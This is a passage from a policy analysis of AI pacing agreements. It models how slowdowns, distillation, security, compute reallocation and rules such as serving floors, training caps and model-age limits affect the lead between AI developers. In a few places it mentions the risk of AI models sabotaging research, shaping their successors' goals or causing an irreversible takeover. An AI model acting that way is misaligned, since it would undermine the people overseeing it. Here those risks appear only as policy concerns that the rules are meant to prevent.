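| 10.5 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 7 |

If spillover stays the same, the gap narrows in both points and months. If tighter security cuts *s* to 1.3, the gap narrows in points but lengthens in months. If *s* falls below 1.1, the gap widens on both measures.

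Reaching 1.1 requires cutting spillover by 45% to offset a 30% slowdown. The cut has to be larger than the slowdown because the follower's own progress doesn't slow, so the leader's yearly gain over that progress falls by 45%, from 10 points to 5.5.

Taken at face value, the reported results suggest that security measures could cut spillover by more than the required amount. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that harvest answers. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence shows a fall of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation supplied three quarters of the spillover in the example, removing about 60% of distillation's benefit would bring *s* down to 1.1.

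Both figures probably overstate the effect, however. They come from the companies, and the first tasks or answers that a distiller collects are probably worth more than the millionth. ChinaTalk also describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, where some sellers offer their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a lot when trained on the reconstructions.

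Coding is especially hard to protect. A model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to reveal those actions, even if it hides its reasoning. A follower can check the resulting code automatically and train on whatever works. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have mainly targeted coding. MiniMax's campaign focused on it and made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. A later campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, also targeted software engineering. Spillover may therefore be falling least in coding, which matters most to a pacing agreement because AI research is mostly software work.

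A more basic objection to crediting pacing with better security is that companies could improve security without slowing down, and the gap would then be even wider. With *s* = 1.3 and the leader advancing at its full 15 points a year, the gap settles at 7.7 points, or just over six months.

The case for slowing has to be about timing. Security work takes months, and a leader that improves quickly may build a dangerous model before the work is finished. Suppose adequate protection is 12 months away and a model valuable enough to motivate a major theft is 12 points above today's best. At full speed, the leader builds that model in just under 10 months and has to guard it with inadequate security for more than two months. At 10.5 points a year, it builds the model in almost 14 months, by which time the protection is ready.

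One successful theft would matter more than any gradual change in *s*, because it would close the gap overnight. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so racing ahead could give China the same capabilities almost immediately. It suggests that slowing down while working urgently on security could produce a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. I think this is the best argument that pacing could widen the gap. But it holds only if companies use the time to improve security, and a rule that only slows training doesn't require them to.

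Governments can also slow the follower's progress. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's view that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with better security, could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In the model, chip controls lower *a* and security lowers *s*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead to gain time for managing risks. If these measures worked, the leaders could slow down further without losing more of their lead. If they failed, or if Chinese chip production grew faster than expected, a plan that depended on them would let the leaders slow down too much.

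### When AI speeds up research

The model holds the leader's pace and the follower's own progress fixed, but both could change if AI does more of the research. Suppose AI would have doubled the leader's pace to 30 points a year while the follower stayed at *a* = 5 and *s* = 1. Without an agreement, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 25. An agreement that held the leader at 15 points a year would keep the gap at 10, so the leader would give up 15 points of potential lead. Comparing the gap with last year's would not reveal this loss, because the gap would not have changed.

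Followers can speed up as well. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains each time they distil a new generation of American models, just as AI may be about to accelerate research. It cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A follower that uses distillation to build a capable research assistant depends less on the leader afterwards.

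Using AI to automate research could undo the reassuring results above. In the slowed case, the leader gains 10.5 points a year and the follower is 2.75 points behind. If AI raises the follower's own progress from 5 to 15 points a year while the agreement keeps the leader at its slower pace, the follower catches up in about five months. The danger is greatest if the agreement restricts automated research in one country just as unrestricted laboratories elsewhere are learning to use it. The danger is smaller if automating research takes a lot of compute, which followers lack.

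### When leaders withhold their models

The model also assumes that followers can copy from the leader's best AI model. They often can't, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead for this reason and cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly.

Longer release delays therefore differ considerably from slower training. In ChinaTalk's example, drafting is worth six months to China, and American companies hold back each model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries' best public models may hardly change.

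The model gives the same result if all copying depends on released models. If the leader gains 15 points a year, with *a* = 5 and *s* = 1, a lasting six-month release delay leaves the follower 10 points behind the best public model, as before, and 17.5 points, or 14 months, behind the leader's best internal model.

Over the first six months, the true gap would grow from 10 points to nearly 12. But the leader would release nothing new in that time, and the follower would come within about 4 points of the best public model. Anyone relying on public tests would wrongly conclude that the delay was eliminating the lead.

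In practice the benefit would be smaller, since staff still change jobs and spies can steal an unreleased model. A release delay also does little for the original purpose of pacing, because the leader's capabilities keep growing.

### What happens if a follower catches up

A follower slows down once it catches up with the leader, because it has nobody left to copy and must rely on its own progress. In the halted example, the follower needs 13 months to close the 10-point gap and would then need two years to gain another 10 points. Epoch AI similarly says that copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up, while new methods of its own could take it past the leader. Epoch adds that copying still helps indirectly, because a company that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead.

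Zvi, on his blog thezvi, relies partly on this distinction. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further on its own. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China was about to take over. Both points are reasonable, but the second requires the government to notice in time. Training a new model takes months, and a Chinese laboratory that had caught up might also keep its best model to itself.

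In a lasting slowdown, the leader keeps its lead if it still improves faster than the follower would by itself, though the gap shrinks. If it improves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, however good the leader's security is. A leader held at 10.5 points a year would stay permanently ahead of a follower whose own pace was 5. If the follower's own pace were 15, a 10-point lead would last only a little over two years, even with no spillover.

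IFP's reasoning suggests that the faster follower is possible. If the compute gap produces a fixed delay of 13 months, an unaided China would stay 13 months behind at full speed, so its own pace would match America's. The gap model with *a* = 5 instead assumes that China would keep falling further behind. The two assumptions give similar results for short halts but could give very different results for a slowdown of several years.

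The faster follower might also be American. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 Meta's laboratory had more than half as much computing power as OpenAI, and American companies can buy the best chips and hire from the leaders. If an agreement slowed only the top two or three companies, such a follower would have nearly everything it needed to pass them, and might do so well before China caught up.

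## What happens to the computing power and money that training no longer uses?

A company that had to cut training would probably use most of the freed chips to serve paying customers, because serving is very profitable and the company must pay for most of the chips anyway. The extra income would help the leaders at first. If the slowdown lasted long enough for cheaper followers to match their products, prices would fall and much of that income would disappear. Chips already on order would keep arriving and could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the agreement ended.

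### Where the freed chips could go

The AI Futures Project sees two main uses for compute that an agreement takes away from training. Companies can earn revenue with it, mostly by serving existing models, or use it for safety research. They could also leave the chips idle or pass them to someone else.

Safety research can use a lot of compute, both for large experiments and for monitoring models while they work, but it brings in no direct revenue. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so using $1 billion of compute for safety instead could cost it up to $6.8 billion in sales. The actual loss would be smaller, because selling that much more would push prices down. Even so, a company is unlikely to give most of its freed compute to safety research unless a rule requires it.

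Leaving chips idle saves very little. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building cost spread over five years, switching everything off would save at most about a tenth of the total yearly cost. A company that rents its chips under a fixed contract might save nothing.

Developers could pass unused chips on fairly easily, because they already rent chips from each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Three months at that rate would cost nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for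 the third quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

If a slowdown led Anthropic to stop renting chips from a rival developer, the rival could train on them or rent them to another company. An agreement that covered only some developers could therefore move training from one company to another instead of reducing it.

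### What serving earns

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, and serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A year earlier, it kept 12 cents after serving costs.

Part of this margin comes from scarcity. Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its available compute, and a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to lower its prices. As demand outgrew the capacity Anthropic had bought in advance, its revenue per dollar of total compute spending rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because of the expensive short-term compute, according to the research firm Sacra. Moving research chips to customers would ease the shortage,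 so a large transfer would probably push the margin below 85%.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 were much weaker. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what the company earned from August to December, while GPT-5 was its main model. They counted all of OpenAI's products because the available figures cover the whole company.

| GPT-5's four months as main model | Estimate |
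|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Serving, including free users | $4 billion |
| Staff, apart from research and development | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

OpenAI roughly broke even on running its products but didn't recover the cost of developing them. In the four months before it replaced GPT-5, it had about $2 billion left after serving costs, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, it would have needed ten months to cover $5 billion of research and development. The $5 billion is a rough figure because there is no clean way to divide research spending between models.

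Competition helped shorten GPT-5's life. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly. An agreement that slowed every strong competitor would give each model more time to earn back its cost, but one that left out a company as strong as Google might give them no extra time.

### What happens to revenue when supply doubles

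Anthropic spent roughly twice as much on research compute as on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so moving half of its research compute to serving would roughly double its serving capacity.

To sell twice as much, the company would normally have to lower its prices. The size of the cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, sales are proportional to *P*^(−*e*), where *P* is the price, and:

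price at which sales double = old price × 2^(−1/*e*)

new revenue = old revenue × 2 × 2^(−1/*e*) = old revenue × 2^(1 − 1/*e*)

The table applies this to Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.29 billion. The last column assumes that, with enough chips, Anthropic could have sold 30% more at the old price. The 30% is invented, but some backlog must exist if demand exceeds supply.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Price cut needed | Revenue | Revenue with a 30% backlog |
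|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | $23.0 billion (1.4 times) | $26.3 billion |
| 1 | 50% | $16.3 billion (no change) | $21.2 billion |
| 0.5 | 75% | $8.1 billion (half) | $13.8 billion |

The compute bill is the same in every row because the same chips are used for different work. At *e* = 2 and with no backlog, Anthropic would gain about $6.7 billion in revenue. If partner fees and marketing took their usual share, it would keep about $5.5 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so moving the chips would have turned that loss into a profit of nearly $5 billion.

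At *e* = 0.5, the company would lose money by selling everything it could produce. It would do better to leave some chips idle or use them to give longer and better answers at the old price.

The value of *e* is uncertain. OpenAI told investors that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage and that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). This shows that customers respond to price, but revenue rises only if usage grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

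Anthropic's experience offers some evidence too. Its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, had a lower price and was more efficient than Opus 5, which together cut the cost of a task by about 40%. In October the company's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion to $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. But Opus 5.5 was also a better model, so the lower price can't explain all of the growth.

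Demand for one company's AI is also more elastic than demand for the whole industry's. If Anthropic alone lowered its prices, it would win customers from OpenAI and Google. Under an agreement, all the leaders would have spare chips at the same time, and they couldn't all grow by taking each other's customers, so they would need new uses for AI. The Observer opinion article *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that many large businesses aren't ready for that, because they have only a handful of agents and some basic tasks that older models already handle.

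Demand is growing very fast, though. The same extra capacity would be much easier to sell over a year than in a month, so a gradual shift from training to serving would lower prices less than a sudden one.

### How much extra income would widen the compute gap

Leaders could use the extra serving income to buy more chips, which would give them a larger advantage once training resumed, but the effect looks fairly small. At Anthropic's October revenue of $81 billion a year, the favourable case of *e* = 2 would add about $34 billion, or $27 billion after partner fees and marketing. At the building cost Epoch gives, this would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts of new data centres a year.

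Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so Anthropic's extra income would expand its capacity by around 13% a year. The same forecasts imply that each company's capacity will multiply by 2.5 to 3 during 2026. If each doubling of the compute gap adds a little over three months to the lead, as IFP estimates, a 13% increase would add about two weeks.

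Investors, rather than income from serving models, fund most of the leaders' growth in chips. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, while its share sale and a private placement in November raised $107 billion. Serving income helps mainly indirectly, because investors and lenders are more willing to finance chips for a company with paying customers.

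Followers would get less from the same shift. Chinese developers have fewer chips to move from research to serving, and export controls limit what they can buy with any extra income.

### What happens when followers match the product

A leading developer can charge a high price while its model does things that others can't. If the best models stop improving, competitors can catch up, and customers can then choose on price. Observer thinks this already happens in most business work, where customers pick the cheapest of several models that do the job equally well.

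Suppose a leader charges $10 for a job that costs $1.50 to serve, which is Anthropic's ratio for early 2026. A follower then releases an equally good open-weight model. Hosting companies can download it without paying for its development, so they could charge $2.50 for the same job and still make a profit. If the leader matches that price, it keeps $1 per job after serving costs instead of $8.50. It would have to sell 8.5 times as many jobs to earn the same amount.

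Prices would keep falling even if capabilities stayed fixed. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to continue making models cheaper to run during a pause. Leading companies could use these improvements too, but they would have to pass much of the saving on to customers because of competition.

A shortage of chips would slow the fall in prices. A Chinese developer with a model as good as Claude could not take over most of Anthropic's customers without the chips to serve them. But large cloud companies have chips and could host the developer's model if it were open-weight. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and distribute its models, but Mint notes that they also compete with it.

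Leading companies can also give customers reasons to stay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic is moving large customers to multi-year contracts, which offer lower prices in return for a minimum spend. It also sells applications, agents and help from its engineers. Sevilla and colleagues add that profits can stay high when customers have few alternatives or a company has found its own niche.

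A halt of a few months would therefore probably raise the leaders' profits, but profits would probably fall if the freeze lasted several years. If the AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, the leaders would have most of that year to earn more from serving models to customers. Prices for easy work would fall sooner, because followers can already do it well.

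### Bills that assume growth

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, in its filing of 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030.

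Anthropic can't avoid most of these payments by using fewer chips. Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier.

Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and by June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, Kahn reports. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also warns that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

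A rough calculation shows how much room Anthropic has. Suppose its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue after partner fees and marketing | $279 billion |
| Compute and other commitments | $452 billion |
| Staff, without stock-based pay, at the third-quarter rate | $10 billion |
| Shortfall | $183 billion |

Anthropic could cover this shortfall. It has about $230 billion in cash after its share sale, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). If revenue averaged $67 billion a year, about a sixth less, the cash would run out at the end of 2030. The calculation leaves out debt payments and any compute beyond the existing commitments. It also leaves out the possibly large revenue Anthropic could earn by using all the new chips to serve customers.

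Fixed contracts also make a price war more likely. A company that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them is better off selling their capacity at almost any price than leaving them idle. If an agreement moved several companies' chips to serving at the same time, each company would have a reason to cut its prices until its chips were in use.

Investors expect growth as well. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion including shares not yet issued, or 22 times its annualised revenue. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect Anthropic to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030, even with sharply rising revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue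 very rarely even double it in a year.

Pacing would also affect what Anthropic plans to do with the money. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and the company thinks it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't pace unless the rest of the industry does, apart from admitting outside evaluators.

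Shareholders couldn't easily stop Anthropic from slowing down. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. The Irish Times reports that the stock market listing was probably Anthropic's last share sale for the foreseeable future, so a lower share price would do less damage now than before the listing. It could still make borrowing more expensive and stock-based pay less attractive to staff.

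### Stored-up compute

Companies could use the chips they gather during a slowdown for research as soon as it ends. The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder" and warns that AI capabilities could rise very fast once an agreement dissolved. The long contracts make such a build-up likely, because companies receive new chips under them whether or not they may use the chips for training.

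The size of the jump depends on how fast compute grows in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects about fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If an agreement held a company's research compute constant while its total compute grew at one of these rates, the company could afterwards multiply its research compute by:

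| Length of agreement | Total compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Total compute grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 years | 6 | 16 |
| 3 years | 16 | 64 |

A stricter agreement would produce a bigger jump. If it first cut research from 60% of a company's compute to 5%, every number in the table would be 12 times larger.

Capability doesn't rise in proportion to training compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute still adds about 8 points on the ECI, 16 times the compute would add about 10 points, or eight months of progress at 15 points a year. A complete two-year halt would have delayed about 30 points of progress, so using the stored chips would by itself recover about a third of that in the next generation of models.

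The actual jump could be much larger because companies might save up training data and untested ideas during the slowdown. The AI Futures Project lists early data generation as one of the main weaknesses of a pause. Companies could also use the chips to run many more AI researchers at once. If those researchers found better methods quickly, an estimate based on training compute alone would be far too low.

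Practical obstacles would slow the jump. A large training run takes months, and a company that moved chips from serving to training would lose the income from serving. Some chips installed for serving would also be unsuitable for pretraining, though many would still work well for reinforcement learning.

The problem is worse for international agreements, because they could last for years or even decades and let far more compute pile up than a purely American slowdown would. For these agreements, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the countries involved would stand to lose their chips if the agreement collapsed.

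### Who would be ahead when training resumed

If an agreement slowed everyone equally, the companies with the most chips would probably gain the most when it ended. If a leader starts with ten times a follower's compute, and its compute grows fourfold a year while the follower's grows 2.5-fold, the leader will have about 26 times as much after two years. IFP estimates this would add more than four months to the leader's advantage, or about half that if followers could still distil its models. Epoch doubts that leaders can keep outgrowing the industry for long, so the ratio may not widen this much.

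If the agreement had slowed only the leader, a follower might have caught up by the end. The leader would then have a similar model but far more computing power. After a one-year halt with fourfold growth in compute, the extra chips would be worth about 5 points, or four months of progress. This stored-up compute would partly protect the leader's position, but using it would end the slowdown with a sudden acceleration.

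However, the company with the best model may not control the chips. Google and Amazon own much of the capacity that Anthropic uses, although long contracts commit them to supplying it. SpaceXAI's commitment is much weaker. After March 2027 it could give 90 days' notice, take back its chips and train its own models on them just as the race resumed.

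## How do different pacing rules treat leaders and followers?

A pacing rule can preserve, shrink or enlarge the leader's advantage, depending on what it limits. A rule that requires every company to devote the same share of its compute to serving customers favours companies that have many of them. Limits on the size of a training run constrain the leader more than its followers. Limits on which models may help with research could leave the leader with worse tools than a competitor outside the agreement.

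This section compares the rules using a simple example in which the leader has 1,000 units of compute and the follower has 100. The leader uses 60% for research of all kinds and the follower uses 90%, roughly the shares at Anthropic and at the two smaller Chinese developers. That gives the leader 600 units for research and the follower 90, a ratio of a little under seven to one.

### Minimum shares for serving and safety research

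The AI Futures Project proposes that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers (a serving floor) and at least 25% for safety research, whose code and results they would publish. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. The project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it as auditors learned what worked.

| Use of compute | Leader now | Leader under the rule | Follower now | Follower under the rule |
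|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 400 | 700 | 10 | 70 |
| Safety research | part of 600 | 250 | part of 90 | 25 |
| Capabilities research | part of 600 | 50 | part of 90 | 5 |

If the leader and the follower must split their compute in the same proportions, the leader has ten times the follower's compute for every purpose. This increases the leader's advantage in research, because the follower had been putting a larger share of its compute into research and so loses a larger fraction of its research compute.

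The follower also has to find seven times as much traffic, while the leader needs less than twice as much. If the follower can't find new customers, its 10 units of serving must make up 70% of the compute it uses. It can then run only 14 units, with less than 1 for capabilities research, and has to switch off the other 86. The leader's advantage in capabilities research becomes 70 to one. The follower could give its service away, which costs little once it has paid for the chips, but it would still need people who wanted to use it. A ceiling of 5% on capabilities research would avoid the problem, since the follower could leave chips idle and still use its 5 units.

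Publishing the safety research would help the follower. The AI Futures Project assumes that this research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute. In the example, the leader's safety work would be worth 50 units of capabilities research and the follower's 5. If both companies could use all of it, the leader would have the equivalent of 105 units and the follower 60, a ratio of less than two to one. The real effect would be smaller because companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Laboratories outside the agreement could also read the published work.

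Applied to Anthropic's compute spending of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, the rule would have required a drastic change:

| | Under the rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | at least $6.27 billion | at most $3.02 billion |
| Published safety research | at least $2.24 billion | not disclosed |
| Capabilities research | at most $0.45 billion | part of at least $5.93 billion |

The $5.93 billion covers all research and internal use, and is about 13 times the $0.45 billion left for capabilities. The cut in capabilities research would be smaller than that, because some of the $5.93 billion paid for safety research and ordinary office work. If those took a fifth of it, capabilities research would be cut by a factor of about 11. The proposal has no separate allowance for staff who use Claude in sales or accounting, so their use would presumably have to fit within the 5%.

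The result also depends on whose chips the rule counts. If the rule included the chips that cloud partners probably use to run Claude, serving's share of Anthropic's compute would rise from about a third to nearly half, even if the company changed nothing. A follower with an open-weight model could similarly claim that the chips hosting companies use to run its model should count.

A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year, 5% of it would equal the leader's old research budget of 600 units after about 21 months. A follower whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would need a little over three years to get back to its old budget of 90 units. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

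### Caps on research and on training runs

Other proposals limit the amount of compute instead of the share. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research and development compute, with a progressive tax below it. A cap of 100 units would cut the leader's compute from 600 to 100 and leave the follower's at 90, so the two would be almost level.

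The choice of baseline can reverse that effect. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests several stopgap rules, including one that would limit compute spending on AI research to 10% of total compute spending at the end of 2026, or to zero. If the 10% limit were based on each company's own spending, the leader would get 100 units and the follower 10. The follower couldn't raise its limit by growing, so the rule would lock in the companies' ranking at the end of 2026.

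MIRI's proposed international agreement would ban any individual training run above 10^24 operations. Ruiloba Portilla also lists two lower thresholds. Companies would have to declare any run above 10^22 operations and get approval for it. They also couldn't use more than 10^23 operations for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The post-training limit would apply to a company that downloaded a strong model and improved it instead of training its own.

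If a cap allows 50 units per run, both companies in the example have enough for a full-sized run, so the leader can no longer train a bigger model than the follower. But after one such run the leader has 550 units left for experiments and the follower has 40, an advantage of nearly 14 to one. The leader can therefore test far more ideas for getting a better model out of the same 50 units, though it keeps that benefit only if its discoveries don't leak.

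MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations is far below the size of recent training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took 66 times as many operations as the cap allows, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as many. At the prices used earlier, a run at the cap costs about $2 million, so every company discussed here could afford one.

The cap would nevertheless protect leaders for a while if it let them keep serving their existing models. A follower that wanted to match GPT-5 would have to do it with 66 times less compute. That would take almost four years if better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, and just under two if they cut it tenfold a year. MIRI's agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, which would probably slow those improvements and make the existing lead last longer.

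### Limits on which models may do research

Some rules directly limit the use of AI systems to build their successors. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the moment when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. The group thinks sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule, because it would slow research only slightly if new models don't speed it up much.

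Amodei wants a shorter wait before a new frontier model may help improve future ones. Common Dreams (2026) gives his figure as 60 to 90 days. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but fairly detailed opinion piece on the plan, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and work on safety and security would probably be exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is currently 14 days.

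To compare these rules, suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on the ECI and improves steadily by 15 points a year. The follower is eight months behind, at 150.

| Rule for the leader | Best model it may use for research |
|---|---|
| No limit | 160 |
| 60-day wait | 157.5 |
| 90-day wait | 156.3 |
| Six-month minimum age, one of Westover's stopgaps | 152.5 |
| Nine-month minimum age | 148.8 |

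Both companies can use the same research assistants if the nine-month rule binds them both and the leader sells its older models. The leader then loses its advantage in tools but keeps its advantage in compute.

If the rule binds only the leader, the follower's own best model is slightly better than any model the leader is allowed to use for research. The follower may also be able to buy access to the leader's newest model, which scores 160 and is off limits to the leader's own researchers. The AI Futures Project sees a benefit in the public getting new models before a company's researchers do, because society has more time to respond. But a foreign laboratory could also get them before the leader's researchers do. The leader could refuse to serve such customers, although Chinese users already buy Claude through resellers. Better tools wouldn't necessarily put the follower ahead, since it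 would still have much less compute for experiments.

Westover also suggests banning models made after January 2026 from AI research. That rule would become stricter every month, because the permitted models would stay the same while new ones improved. A follower eight months behind would reach the January level by about September 2026. If the rule didn't apply to the follower, it would have better research tools than the leader from then on.

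Amodei's wait is milder and mainly limits how often the cycle can repeat. With a 90-day wait, a company could use a new generation to help develop its successor about four times a year, and with a 60-day wait, about six times. The rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, calls the waits "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

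The definition of a new frontier model could also give an American follower an advantage over an American leader. Suppose the wait applies only to models that are significantly better than any existing one. A leader finishes such a model and has to wait 90 days. A rival finishes an equally good model 60 days later. Because it isn't better than the leader's, the rival can use it for research immediately, 30 days before the leader can use its own. Applying the wait to every model above a set capability level would prevent this.

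### Limits on risk and capability

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would combine their estimates. The group gives the example of a limit of 1% a month for each company. For this example, it assumes that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and that careful regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China get ahead.

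The arithmetic depends on how many companies take the risk and for how long. With three companies, each at 1% a month, the total reaches 40% after 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 0.40

With six companies the total would be 64%. Followers with weaker models would probably stay well below the limit at first, so the leader would have to slow down earlier. But a capable follower with poor safeguards could reach the limit before a more careful leader did. Unlike a compute cap, this rule rewards companies for reducing the danger, because they can keep advancing if they do.

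It also relies heavily on judgement. Westover objects to a similar approach, in which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to use disputed opinions, and might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A model that never leaves the company could also help a follower if someone stole the methods behind it, and a check on deployment would miss that danger.

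Capability thresholds are a related idea. Under Amodei's fifth principle, as Hot Air summarises it, a government agency would block models above a set capability until their developers met safety and security requirements. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can make a model more useful without improving its predictions, so a perplexity limit would have to be combined with other measures, as Pachocki accepts.

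A common ceiling stops the leader first and lets followers continue until they reach it. In the earlier example of a complete halt, a follower needed 13 months to close a 10-point gap, so a ceiling that lasted longer than that would erase the lead. Amodei's version gives the leader a way past the threshold, but a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does not. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules.

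### Should followers be exempt?

Small developers can argue that they don't create the most dangerous models and can't afford the same paperwork. If an audit team cost every company $20 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's compute bill and 5% of Z.ai's at the spending rates given earlier.

Amodei says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most capable models.

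However, an exemption from a strict rule has to be very narrow. If the 70% and 25% floors applied only to the leader, the leader would have 50 units for capabilities research, while an exempt follower would have up to 90 for research of all kinds. A company that uses 90% of its compute for research needs only 56 units in total to match the leader's 50. At that share, any exempt company with more than about an eighteenth of the leader's compute could do more capabilities research than the leader. Meta's laboratory had more than half of OpenAI's computing power in December 2025, so it would be far too large for an exemption.

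A fixed allowance would avoid a sudden jump at the exemption line. Suppose every company could use its first 20 units for any research and 5% of the rest for capabilities. The leader could then use up to 69 units for capabilities and the follower up to 24. The follower could still do useful work, and it wouldn't lose its allowance as it grew.

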